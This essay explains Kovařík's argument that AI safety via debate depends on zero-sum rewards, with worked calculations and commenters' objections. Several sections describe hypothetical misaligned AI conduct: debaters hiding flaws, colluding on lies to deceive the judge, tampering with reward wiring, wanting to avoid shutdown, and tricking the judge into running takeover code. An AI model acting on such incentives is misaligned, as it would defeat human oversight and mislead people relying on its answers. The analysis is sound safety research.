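# Vojtěch Kovařík's "AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate" and the limits of AI safety via debate

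## AI safety via debate and its zero-sum rule

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions truthfully when the people training them cannot check the answers. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, who names a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *AI safety via debate* while all three worked at OpenAI. They made the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

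Vojtěch Kovařík was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Czech Technical University when he and Ryan Carey wrote *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which presents a mathematical model of AI debate. On 3 July 2020 he published "AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate" on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, and argued that AI safety via debate depends on the zero-sum rule.

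### Answers that a judge cannot check

Training by reward requires a way to decide what earns a reward. In chess, the rules determine this. For a vaguer task, such as recommending a film, developers can use human approval, which works as long as people can recognise a good result. Irving and colleagues mention a simulated robot that learns to do a backflip. Anyone can tell whether the robot landed, even though no human could steer its joints by hand.

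Even this fails on some tasks, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person judging it, and approval then rewards the flawed answer as much as a sound one. Kovařík and Carey give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. Nobody could have trained it by asking experts to approve each move, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to them.

An obvious remedy is to have a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's answer. A judge who would never have found a flaw may still recognise it once someone points it out. But the criticism can also have flaws that the judge misses, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. In debate, this exchange continues until it reaches a point simple enough for a human to settle. In its 2018 announcement *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI compared the judge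 to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater aims to maximise its own probability of winning, which makes the game zero-sum.

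The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for instance that the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing. Unlike in a school debate, nobody assigns sides, so neither debater has to defend a falsehood. The debate takes place during training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without a debate. Since people may not have time to judge every debate, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates.

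"AI safety via debate" uses the running example "Where should I go on vacation?", with debaters called Alice and Bob. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped listening here would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

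The judge's feeling of certainty is not a good reason to end the debate. A judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement because they had forgotten about passports, then sure of Alaska after the third because they had never heard of the expedited service. The rules also penalize changing your answer. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and she had no defence of Alaska. This would be too harsh for friends planning a trip, but in training it gives Alice a reason to open with the best destination she can find. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, two statements would be enough, because Bob would beat any opening other than the best destination by naming a better one, so Alice could only win by naming the best one first.

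All this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The authors say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that two well-trained debaters will both try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, that ordinary training methods will produce this behaviour, and that the debaters will be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

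"AI safety via debate" tested a toy version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate version, an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing three pixels each, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. The result favours the central claim, but the conditions were easy. The experimenters had told one side to be honest, and the debaters could not fake pixels, whereas language gives a liar far more ways to mislead a judge.

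### How one line of argument can stand for all of them

A debate about Bali could have gone many other ways. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sketches some of them as a branching tree. Alice might have said that Bali is too hot, and Bob would have replied that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. She might then have praised Alaska's pleasant summers, and Bob would have pointed out that it is January. Other branches deal with jet lag or the length of the flight. The full argument for Bali is the whole tree, with every objection and every reply. No judge has time to read all of it, but a debate follows only a single path from the root to a leaf.

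Yet the judge can learn something about the branches that nobody explored. Suppose Alice wants to win and is good at foreseeing which objections will succeed. If she could have won by bringing up the heat or the jet lag, she would have done so. She brought up the passport instead, and that objection failed, so the others would presumably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on an astronomical number of possible games, but a single game between two strong players is evidence of which moves were good.

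The inference fails if either supposition is false. If Alice is much weaker than Bob, she may overlook the winning objection. Developers can guard against that by having a system debate a copy of itself. If Alice sees the winning objection but prefers not to raise it, Bali survives only because nobody attacked its weak point, and the judge cannot tell this debate from an honest one.

The same dependence shows up more exactly in an arithmetic example from the 2018 paper, which is to count the primes in a range too long to check. A small version uses the numbers up to 100, which include 25 primes, 15 in the lower half and 10 in the upper. Alice claims there are 26, and she must then say how many are in each half. Her two figures have to add up to 26, so at least one must be false. If she gives 15 and 11, Bob challenges the upper half. Alice has to split it again, and Bob keeps picking the part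 that contains the extra prime: first 76 to 100, then 89 to 100, 89 to 94, 89 to 91, and finally 91 alone, which Alice must now call prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and gives Bob the win. The judge needs only a few additions and one division to catch the false count, and doubling the range would add only one more round.

If Bob had instead challenged the lower half at the start, where Alice's figure of 15 is correct, she could have answered every further question truthfully. The judge would have found nothing wrong, and the false total of 26 would have won. The judge's arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether Bob looks for the weakest part of Alice's answer. The reward rule has to give him a reason to look.

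In an idealised complexity-theory model, debate with optimal play lets a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. If the same judge checks answers without a debate, it can only handle questions in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

### Zero-sum games and constant totals

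A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. The payoffs people usually attach to winning, drawing and losing do not quite fit, since they add up to 1:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total | Alice, less ½ | Bob, less ½ | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins | 1 | 0 | 1 | +½ | −½ | 0 |
| Draw | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob wins | 0 | 1 | 1 | −½ | +½ | 0 |

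Game theorists call a game constant-sum if its payoffs always add up to the same total. The right-hand columns show why the difference between this and a zero-sum game is harmless. Subtracting ½ from every payoff makes the total zero without changing any choice. Say one argument gives Alice a 70% chance of winning and another 60%, with no draws. Her expected payoffs are 0.7 and 0.6 on the first scale and 0.2 and 0.1 on the second. On both scales, choosing the better argument raises her expected payoff by 0.1 and lowers Bob's by the same amount. The original debate game is constant-sum because the two debaters' chances of winning always add up to 1. Irving and colleagues also consider a finer scale, on which the judge gives Alice any score *a* between −1 and 1 and Bob gets −*a*, so that a losing debater has less reason to gamble on a wild argument.

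Draws keep debate zero-sum as long as the debaters' payoffs add up to the same total as when one of them wins. Irving and Askell allow draws and expect many if truth is the winning strategy, since a debater who contradicts a true answer would lose.

The zero-sum rule is easy to break without noticing. Endriss (2024) gives an example from football in his lecture slides *Zero-Sum Games*. World Cup matches used to award two points for a win and one each for a draw, so the total was always two. Since 1994 a win has earned three points, so the total is three when a team wins and two when the match is drawn. Two teams that met twice could therefore agree to take turns winning and get three points each, instead of the two each they would get from two draws. Under the old scoring, they would have gained nothing from such a deal.

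"Zero-sum" describes only the debaters' payoffs. In *Game Theory Intro*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that interests can be exactly opposed only between two players. With three, two could gain at the third's expense even if the total never changed. Kovařík and Carey accordingly treat the judge as part of the rules, without a payoff, so the debaters' payoffs can sum to zero even when the judge is misled.

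Opposed payoffs also make a game much easier to analyse. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Many games have several equilibria with very different payoffs. For example, if two friends mainly want to meet but both prefer one café to the other, meeting at either café is an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium. This payoff is called the value of the game.

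To prove this, suppose one equilibrium gives Alice a 60% chance of winning and another gives her 50%. In the first, Bob cannot improve his chances by changing his strategy. Anything that lowers Alice's chances raises his, so he cannot push her below 60% while she keeps her strategy. That strategy therefore guarantees her at least 60% against any opponent. But then she could do better in the second equilibrium by switching to it, so the second is not an equilibrium. The proof requires a fixed total because Bob might otherwise be able to lower Alice's chances without raising his own.

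Kovařík and Carey use this to analyse a debate's answers and arguments separately. Once both debaters have given their answers, the argument that follows is itself a zero-sum game with its own value, so each pair of answers can be reduced to one number. If the best arguments on both sides favour Bali over Alaska, answering Alaska against Bali is worth 0 to Alice, and she can know this before the argument begins. Debaters can then choose their answers by comparing these numbers. However, the numbers measure what will persuade this judge, and only the central claim connects persuasion with truth. Kovařík and Carey use their model to study when that connection holds.

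Whether training reaches an equilibrium is less certain. Endriss cites Julia Robinson's 1951 proof that if two players repeat a zero-sum game, each time choosing the best reply to the mix of moves the opponent has played so far, the frequencies of their moves converge to a Nash equilibrium. Training neural networks by having them play against copies of themselves is messier, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees a stable result. For example, they describe how both debaters could become honest and, for lack of practice, forget how to expose lies. If one then started lying again, it would win for a while.

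They also considered making debate less competitive, because training systems to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive. One option was to reward both debaters whenever both act honestly. They concluded that this seems to make matters worse, because nobody has a prior definition of honesty, so the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are both false.

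## Kovařík's argument against shared rewards

Kovařík starts with a single AI system and arrives at debate by fixing its problems. He imagines an optimiser, a program that looks for ways to maximise any well-defined quantity it is given. It may be very powerful and have an accurate model of the world. To use it as an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, someone asks it a question and gives it a reward of 1 if they like the answer and 0 if they don't.

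He accepts that this is a bad idea if the optimiser is powerful, because it might tamper with its reward or escape the computer that confines it. For the sake of argument, he makes the strong assumption that someone has solved these problems and that the optimiser cares only about the reward for its answer. Michael Cohen, in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, published shortly before Kovařík's post, worries that each debater has an incentive to trick the human into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in that debater's favour. Kovařík regards such dangers as a problem for any advanced AI system, with or without an opponent, though commenters on his post doubted that they can be separated so neatly from the problems of debate.

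### From one oracle to two debaters

Even a well-behaved oracle has two defects. If Kovařík asks it what to eat this evening and it suggests pancakes, he doesn't know whether to give a 1 or a 0, because pancakes seem fine but he would like some other foods better. The more serious defect is that nobody can define "actually good" precisely enough to reward it, so the oracle looks for answers that seem good to a human. Many of those answers would be disastrous if someone acted on them, and the oracle can produce them without malice.

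To get something better than a merely acceptable answer like pancakes, Kovařík runs two copies of the optimiser and rewards the one whose answer he prefers, or flips a coin if he has no preference. He finds it easy to say that chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, but odd to rate vanilla from 0 to 10. A copy that suggests pancakes now loses whenever the other copy suggests something better.

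To deal with hidden flaws, Kovařík asks one copy for an answer and rewards the other for finding flaws in it. If the critic points out something that the human accepts as a flaw, the critic gets 1 and the answerer gets 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed. This doesn't catch flaws that the critic can't find or the human can't confirm. It also favours the critic too much, because some things look like flaws but aren't, so he lets the two argue back and forth.

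AI safety via debate combines the two repairs. Each copy gives an answer and attacks the other's, and the human chooses the better answer. From the outside, the pair looks like a single oracle that takes a question and returns the winning answer. In both repairs, one copy gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so the rewards always sum to 1.

Kovařík claims only that this is safer than the oracle he started with, since a debater who gives an obviously flawed answer will lose. How safe it is depends on the judge. He wouldn't be sure that a medieval debate about whether the Earth goes round the Sun would reach the right answer. He would therefore look for the largest class of questions on which there are strong reasons, ideally a proof, to trust debate, and use it only for those.

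### Changes that help and changes that harm

Kovařík hopes that some changes to the rules, such as adding cross-examination, will make debate strictly safer. In cross-examination, a debater can question earlier copies of its opponent. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, explains why they introduced it. They had people debate physics puzzles, with one side defending a wrong answer, and found that the dishonest side could use ambiguous words to avoid refutation.

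In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Displacement" could mean the volume below the waterline taken up by the ice alone, or by the ice and air together. The volume of the ice alone does increase, but that need not make the water spill over. An increase in the combined volume would make it spill over, but the combined volume does not increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning avoided the latest objection, and the honest one had trouble explaining the switch in 250 characters.

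In cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the original claim, which meaning it intended. The copy does not know which objection is coming. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In an idealised model, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which most theorists believe is larger. Barnes and colleagues also found cross-examination promising in practice, but thought a sufficiently evasive liar might still defeat it.

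Cross-examination gives the debaters a new move but does not change their rewards. When a contradiction wins the debate for one debater, the other still loses.

Kovařík warns against penalising both debaters if the debate is inconclusive, and against rewarding both if they both propose good solutions. He thinks these changes would probably make ordinary discussions between people more productive. In AI safety via debate, though, these changes would let the debaters gain or lose together.

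Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume, when the debaters had room to continue but raised no further objections, that there were no obvious objections the judges would have accepted. Judges could also treat any claim both debaters agreed on as true. These inferences are reasonable if each debater wants to expose the other. But if the debaters get more reward for staying silent, the same instructions lead the judge to accept an argument with a flaw that both debaters know about.

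### The confused judge

Kovařík gives the example of a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. He says the debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but that doing so becomes counterproductive if it means both debaters lose.

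He gives no further figures, and the calculations from here on are not his. Whether he is right depends on what the 5% means. Suppose it is a gain of 5 percentage points that applies only if the judge is not confused, and that the debater, Alice, starts with a 50% chance of winning. If she speaks, the judge has a 90% chance of following her, and she then wins 55% of the time. This adds 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 to her expected payoff. If the remaining 10% of cases count as a draw, they add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If they count as a joint loss, they add nothing.

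| What Alice does | Alice | Bob | Total | Alice minus Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Points out the flaw; confusion is a draw | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Points out the flaw; confusion means both lose | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

So Kovařík's conclusion holds here, although the margin is only half a percentage point. The harm to the user is larger, because Bob's fatally flawed proposal wins 50% of the time if Alice says nothing, compared with 40.5% if she speaks.

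The result also depends on how well Alice is doing. If her starting chance is *p*, speaking under the joint penalty gives her an expected payoff of 0.9 × (*p* + 0.05), which is less than *p* whenever *p* is above 45%. At 30% she should still speak, because doing so raises her expected payoff to 0.315, but at 80% speaking would lower it to 0.765. The penalty therefore gives debaters who are level or ahead a reason to stay silent, and two copies of the same system will often be about level. If confusion counts as a draw, speaking raises her expected payoff at every starting chance below 95%, the highest that leaves room for a gain of 5 percentage points.

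The joint penalty most discourages Alice from mentioning flaws that are hard to explain, which are also the ones a judge is least likely to notice unaided. If she starts with a 50% chance of winning and mentioning a flaw carries a 10% risk of confusion, she will mention it only if it would, if understood, raise her chance by more than about 5.6 percentage points. At a 30% risk, the threshold rises to more than 21 points. When confusion counts as a draw, any gain is enough, whatever the risk.

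With a milder penalty, Alice would speak up in Kovařík's own example. If each debater received 0.1 when the judge was confused, she would receive 0.505 by speaking, slightly more than by keeping quiet. But she would still stay silent about a flaw worth 4 points. When a debater's starting chance is 50%, any shared reward below the half point for a draw leaves some flaws that the debater would not gain by mentioning.

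The example is weaker if the 5% is Alice's overall gain, with the risk of confusion already included. Speaking then raises her chance of winning from 50% to 55%, so she should speak if joint failure is no worse than an ordinary loss. Because speaking also brings a 10% risk of joint failure, she should stay silent only if joint failure is worse than an ordinary loss by more than half the value of a win (0.05 ÷ 0.1). Kovařík treats an inconclusive debate as a loss for both debaters, so his conclusion requires the 5-point gain to apply only when the judge is not confused.

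### Total and difference

Kovařík's more general claim is that any departure from fully adversarial incentives will likely create a trade-off between pointing out the opponent's flaws and keeping up the total reward that the debaters share. He gives no formula, but simple algebra supplies one. If Alice receives *A* and Bob receives *B*, then

*A* = ½(*A* + *B*) + ½(*A* − *B*).

Alice's reward is half the total plus half the difference between her reward and Bob's. When the total is fixed, she can only do better by raising the difference, so every objection that hurts Bob more than it hurts her is worth making. When the total can change, she also has to consider an objection's effect on the total, and she does better by staying silent if speaking would lower the total by more than it raises the difference.

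In the table, pointing out the flaw raises the difference between Alice's reward and her opponent's by 0.09 under either rule, because a confused judge treats both debaters alike. Alice's reward is half the sum of the total and this difference. With a draw, the total stays at 1, so she gains 0.045 by speaking. With a joint loss, the total falls by 0.10, so she loses 0.005.

The formula also shows that a fixed fee for each debater is harmless. It raises the total payment but doesn't depend on anything they do in the debate, so it doesn't change their decisions. A shared bonus for every flaw revealed would encourage the debaters to point out flaws, but it would also reward them for planting flaws for each other to find.

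Rewarding both debaters for good proposals creates a stronger incentive to stay silent. Suppose a win is still worth 1 and a loss 0, but each debater gets 1 if both proposals look good to the judge. Alice sees a hidden flaw in Bob's proposal. If she says nothing, both proposals look good and she gets 1. An attack that is certain to succeed also gets her 1. Since 1 is the maximum reward, no attack can earn her more than silence, and one that might backfire earns her less on average. In terms of the formula, a successful attack lowers the total from 2 to 1 and raises the difference from 0 to 1, so her reward stays at 1.

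A smaller shared reward would help somewhat. If each debater received 0.75 when both proposals looked good, and a failed attack left the attacker with nothing, Alice would attack only if she had more than a 75% chance of success. In a constant-sum game where two good proposals mean a draw, the threshold would be 50%.

The judge can only reward proposals that look good, and Kovařík brought in a second copy of the oracle because such proposals can have hidden flaws. If both debaters receive the full reward for looking good, each is in the same position as the original oracle, and neither has a reason to check the other. The shared reward for honesty that Irving and colleagues considered has a similar weakness, because the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

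### When debaters meet again

The argument so far concerns single debates. Irving and colleagues also consider debaters that use information from earlier debates, and say that this does not change optimal play because the games are zero-sum.

Suppose Alice and Bob are evenly matched and hold a hundred debates. Each has a strategy that guarantees at least a 50% chance of winning against any opponent, and can use it in every debate regardless of what happened before. Each can therefore secure an average of at least 50 wins. Since there are only a hundred wins to share, neither can expect more than 50 against an opponent who plays well. A deal that gave Alice 51 would leave Bob with 49, and he could do better by ignoring it. Threats also fail, because Bob cannot push Alice's average below 50 if she keeps to her strategy.

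Shared rewards can give the debaters something to bargain over. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns noticing a flaw in the other's proposal. Pointing it out raises the speaker's chance of winning from 50% to 58% if the judge follows, but there is a 10% risk that the judge gets confused and both lose. Speaking is worthwhile in a single debate, since the speaker gets 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.522 and the other gets 0.378. But they average 0.45 per debate if both speak whenever they can, compared with 0.5 if both keep quiet.

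A debater who breaks the silence by pointing out flaws gains 0.022 in that debate. If the opponent responds in kind and both keep pointing out flaws, each loses an average of 0.05 in every later debate. In a long series with no fixed end, both can therefore do better by staying silent about each other's flaws. If confusion counted as a draw, speaking would earn one debater 0.572 and the other 0.428. That averages 0.5, the same as silence, so they would gain nothing by both staying silent.

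This additional danger arises only if the debaters remember earlier debates and care about later rewards. Training each debater only on the reward from the current debate would remove the motive for a truce, but it would not help with the confused judge in Kovařík's example, where the debaters already benefit from staying silent in a single debate.

In Kovařík's example, one debater notices a flaw, compares the likely rewards and decides not to mention it. The debaters have no secret pact, and the opponent may not know that the flaw exists. Looking for hidden messages between the debaters would therefore miss the problem, because there may be none to find.

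### How far the claim goes

The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, planned to summarise the post as arguing that debate relies crucially on a zero-sum game to make debaters point out each other's flaws. In this summary, penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate could lead one to keep quiet about a flaw if mentioning it might confuse the judge.

Kovařík suggests judging a new debate rule by imagining that the debaters are greedy and extremely clever humans, and being wary if the rule would create a conflict of interest. Such a debater would look for contradictions if allowed to question an opponent's earlier self. If confusing the judge meant that both sides lost, the debater would hesitate to raise anything complicated. The test is useful because it needs no probabilities, and nobody designing a debate would know how likely a particular objection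 is to confuse a particular judge.

Kovařík says that the two changes will "very likely" break AI safety via debate, and that other departures from adversarial incentives will "likely" create the trade-off. The arithmetic supports both qualifications. A shared reward makes it possible for a debater to gain by staying silent, but whether it does depends on how much the total falls, how much the difference rises and how well the debater is already doing. Kovařík is firmer in his conclusion that he considers fully adversarial rewards critical if the purpose of debate is to help a human check whether an AI system's answers are safe.

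Kovařík does not object to shared rewards in every use of argument. If two AI systems are meant to improve a person's reasoning rather than expose flaws in each other's answers, penalising both when the person becomes confused could be desirable. He thinks such applications are worth pursuing, provided that people say which application they have in mind. Later experiments with cooperative debate have pursued them. He would assume by default that AI safety via debate is meant to find flaws, but he says he is quite uncertain about this and asks for the views of people closer to the research.

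## Shared interests between debaters with opposed rewards

The calculations so far assume that each debater wants only its reward. Several commenters on Kovařík's post doubted that training would produce such debaters. A reward rule can fix the total reward the judge gives out, but it cannot guarantee that the debaters disagree about everything else they might bring about. If both prefer some other outcome to an ordinary debate, they have a shared interest even under a zero-sum rule.

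### Where a shared interest can come from

Both debaters might gain by tampering with the reward. Suppose the judge rewards a debater by sending a pulse through a wire, and each debater comes to care about the signal in its own wire. In a normal debate only one wire carries a pulse, but if someone rewired them, both could carry a strong current at once. Evenly matched debaters each expect half a win from debating. If rewiring is worth a full win to each of them, working together to persuade someone to do it has a higher expected reward than debating whenever the chance of success is above 50%, even if failure leaves both with nothing.

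Training can also teach the debaters different proxies for winning. Suppose the judge presses a button if Alice wins and leaves it alone if Bob wins. During training, pressing the button always sent a current through the wire behind it, so a debater that cared about the press would get the same reward as one that cared about the current. If Alice has learned to want the button pressed and Bob has learned to want no current, both get what they want when someone cuts the wire and then presses the button. The commenter who raised this thought debate could work with either proxy, provided both debaters had learned the same one.

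Even debaters with exactly opposite preferences can cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Kovařík accepted this and gave his own example, in which he thinks something is chocolate and someone who hates him thinks it is poison, so both are happy for him to eat it. Debaters could similarly make the verdict depend on an event they disagree about, so that Alice wins if it happens and Bob wins if it doesn't. If Alice thinks the event is 80% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely, she expects to win with 80% probability and he expects to win with 60%. Both prefer this bet to a debate that each has a 50% chance of winning, although their rewards still add up to 1. The bet only works if they still disagree once each knows what the other believes. Otherwise, each would treat the other's willingness to bet as a reason to reconsider.

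A debater might care about something besides the debate, such as its own survival. It would then have a reason to debate well so that nobody replaces it, and during training it could look just like a debater that only wants to win. Two such debaters might both prefer that nobody be able to switch either of them off.

One commenter also explained why opposition might still protect the judge. If the debaters' preferences are perfectly opposed, any trick that helps one hurts the other, who then has a reason to block it. Bob, for example, would try to stop Alice from brainwashing the judge. Bizarre outcomes may also be easier to avoid than to reach, since they rarely happen by chance. But this defence requires the debaters to disagree about every outcome they could bring about, and the commenter who described the tampering saw no way to ensure this with reinforcement learning.

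### Kovařík's three sub-problems

Kovařík replied that he agreed with "Paul and Donald" but had been trying to make a different point. He divided the task of making debate work into three sub-problems:

- A: ensure that the debaters use words to get a human to pick them as the winner, and that this is their only ultimate goal.
- B: once A holds, ensure that they do this by convincing the human that their answer is better.
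- C: once A and B hold, ensure that they only convince people of things that are safe and useful.

Bribery shows the difference between A and B. A debater who offers the judge a bribe uses only words and wants only to be picked, so A holds, but B fails because the debater does not win by making its answer look better. Kovařík and Carey point out that bribes and threats can work even if the debater could never carry them out, as long as the judge believes it could. Kovařík also says B fails if the debaters together persuade the judge to reward both, or if one can brainwash the judge with a single claim before the other can respond.

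Tampering, mismatched stand-ins and a wish to survive are all failures of A, which Kovařík leaves aside as a problem for any advanced AI system. Developers would have to confine the system, make sure it does not want to tamper, or use one too weak to do so. Kovařík thinks anyone who relies on one debater to stop the other from tampering has already made a mistake. A commenter replied that nobody can hear a debate inside a perfectly sealed box and that a sufficiently weak system won't achieve much, but allowed that some combination of a fairly weak system and a fairly weak box might be both safe and useful. The commenter also thought it might be possible to use debate safely, but only with debaters carefully designed to be safe in a debate.

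Kovařík is willing to rely on the other debater for B and C. Restating the post's thesis in these terms, he said that people who discuss debate often focus on C, which seems fair to him, but that shared rewards will break B. In the confused-judge example, A holds throughout because the debater only wants to win, yet it still does better by keeping quiet. The comments therefore don't refute his argument that debate needs a zero-sum rule, but the commenters' cases show that the rule isn't enough. Debate also needs debaters who have no way, or no wish, to gain together outside the rule.

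### Copies of the same system

Disagreement about facts is harder to assign to A, because two debaters who want only to be picked could still agree to a bet. Kovařík said he had assumed the debaters were copies of each other, which would rule out most such cases. The assumption fits the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which debaters are trained through self-play. Kovařík could not see how two copies would diverge during a debate, though he admitted this was not a strong argument.

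The bet requires a disagreement that persists after the debaters exchange views, and copies would have less reason to keep disagreeing because they start with the same assumptions. Copies can still notice different things, as in the confused-judge example, where one debater spots a flaw that the other may have missed. But a debater can end that kind of disagreement by mentioning what it has noticed.

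Another commenter said that the debaters should be about equally intelligent. Kovařík agreed that a symmetric debate seems to need this, and noted that debaters who are copies of each other meet the requirement automatically. He doubted that it was enough, because even under symmetric rules, some false claims may be easier to defend than to attack, and some ways of manipulating a person may be easier to carry out than to prevent.

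Using two copies of the same model as debaters gives them equal ability and, in most cases, the same beliefs and the same proxy for winning, but it does not make their interests opposed. If each copy cares about the signal in its own wires, both can still gain from rewiring. If one copy cares about an outcome beyond the debate, such as which policy a government adopts, the other probably wants the same outcome, and giving them opposed rewards does not change that.

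### Winning by ending the debate

The takeover that Michael Cohen fears in *The “AI Debate” Debate* doesn't require the debaters to share an interest. Only one debater can win by getting the human to run its code, so the rewards can still add up to 1. Alice has strong incentives both to stop Bob's attempt and to make her own.

Cohen therefore doubts that an opponent gives the human much protection. He compares the debaters to two equally good basketball players who shoot at the same hoop from opposite ends of the three-point line. Their balls may collide above the hoop and miss, but if the shot isn't too difficult and both keep trying, he thinks one of them will probably score. Similarly, he does not expect the human to be much less likely to trust one of two manipulative debaters than to trust a single manipulative system.

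The danger depends on how far ahead the debaters plan. Cohen is fairly sure that a chatbot concerned only with the human's next input would never construct an argument that threatened humanity, but he expects that one that planned far enough ahead very likely would. Developers could start with short debates and lengthen them until the answers became useful, but the safe length might vary greatly between topics. A debate about how to stop people from deploying dangerous AI could be especially risky. Cohen prefers to put the human judge in a sealed room and end the debate as soon as the judge leaves. A debater would then gain nothing by tricking the judge into going out to run some code, because the result would be settled before the code ran.

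Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model can be extended to include this kind of shortcut. In the basic version, the judge carries out an experiment after the arguments, such as comparing two restaurants' menus, and uses the result to set the payoffs, with Bob's always the negative of Alice's. They suggest adding "dangerous experiments", which bypass the debate and directly set both payoffs and the error in the final answer. The extended definition doesn't require the two payoffs to add up to zero, so such an experiment could reward both debaters at once.

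Kovařík thought that Cohen's post was mainly about B. But code that settles a debate takes the decision away from the judge, which looks more like a failure of A. The two are hard to separate because the debaters act through words in both cases. They might persuade a judge to declare a joint victory, which Kovařík counts under B, or to run a program that records one, which looks like tampering and so belongs under A. The distinction matters because he considers it acceptable to rely on the opposing debater for B but a mistake to do so for A.

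His division is more useful for distinguishing remedies. Cohen's sealed room makes one kind of shortcut pointless without any help from the opponent, but it doesn't settle whether the reward rule gives debaters a reason to expose flaws. The division also treats A as either holding or failing. A trained debater might care a great deal about winning and a little about something else, and developers would then need to know how strong the other motive can be before debate stops working.

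### A model with a small shared preference

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a simple model of such mixed motives. The debaters know the true answer to a question with two possible answers, and the judge does not. Each debater receives 1 if the judge picks that debater, and also puts some weight on whether the judge reaches the right answer. Suppose both weights are negative, so that each debater prefers the judge to be wrong and loses *d* whenever the judge is right.

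Alice answers first, and Bob hears her answer before giving his own. If they agree, the judge must accept their answer and picks one debater at random. If they disagree, they present evidence in rounds. Each piece of evidence for the false answer adds 1 to its score in the judge's mind, and each piece for the true answer adds slightly more, say 1.1, so the truth gains 0.1 per round. A judge who initially thinks the false answer about seven times as likely gives it a head start of roughly 2 on this scale, so the truth needs about twenty rounds to catch up. Sornwanee assumes the debate is long enough for this.

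| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Judge accepts | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | ½ − *d* | ½ − *d* | 1 − 2*d* |
| True | False | True | 1 − *d* | −*d* | 1 − 2*d* |
| False | True | True | −*d* | 1 − *d* | 1 − 2*d* |
| False | False | False | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The debaters' total reward changes with the outcome, so the game is not zero-sum. Each debater would receive *d* more if both lied than if both told the truth, which gives them a shared interest in deceiving the judge. They don't need to persuade the judge, who must accept any answer they agree on.

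Backward induction, which means working out the last decision first, shows whether they will act on this interest. In an example with *d* = 0.2, if Alice has told the truth, Bob gets 0.3 by agreeing and −0.2 by lying, so he agrees. If Alice has lied, Bob gets 0.5 by going along with the lie and 0.8 by telling the truth and winning outright, so he exposes her. Alice can foresee both replies, so she expects 0.3 from telling the truth and −0.2 from lying. She therefore tells the truth, and Bob does too.

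Both debaters lie, however, once *d* exceeds ½. Sornwanee's theorem covers two debaters only when *d* is below ¼, but the same table gives the result for larger values. If Alice lies, Bob gets 1 − *d* for exposing her and ½ for joining her, so he joins her when *d* is above ½. Alice then gets ½ by lying and only ½ − *d* by telling the truth, so she lies. Bob joins the lie only when the shared preference is worth more to him than the half of the prize he would gain by winning alone instead of sharing the win.

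The formula for total and difference gives the same threshold. When Bob exposes Alice's lie, the difference between his payoff and hers rises from 0 to 1, while the total falls by 2*d*. Bob gains half of the first change and loses half of the second, so his payoff changes by ½ − *d*.

The order of answers matters only above the threshold. Suppose the debaters answer simultaneously, as in Kovařík and Carey's basic model. If *d* is below ½, each does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. If *d* is above ½, each does best by giving the same answer as the other, so there is one Nash equilibrium in which both tell the truth and another in which both lie. Both debaters prefer the one in which they lie.

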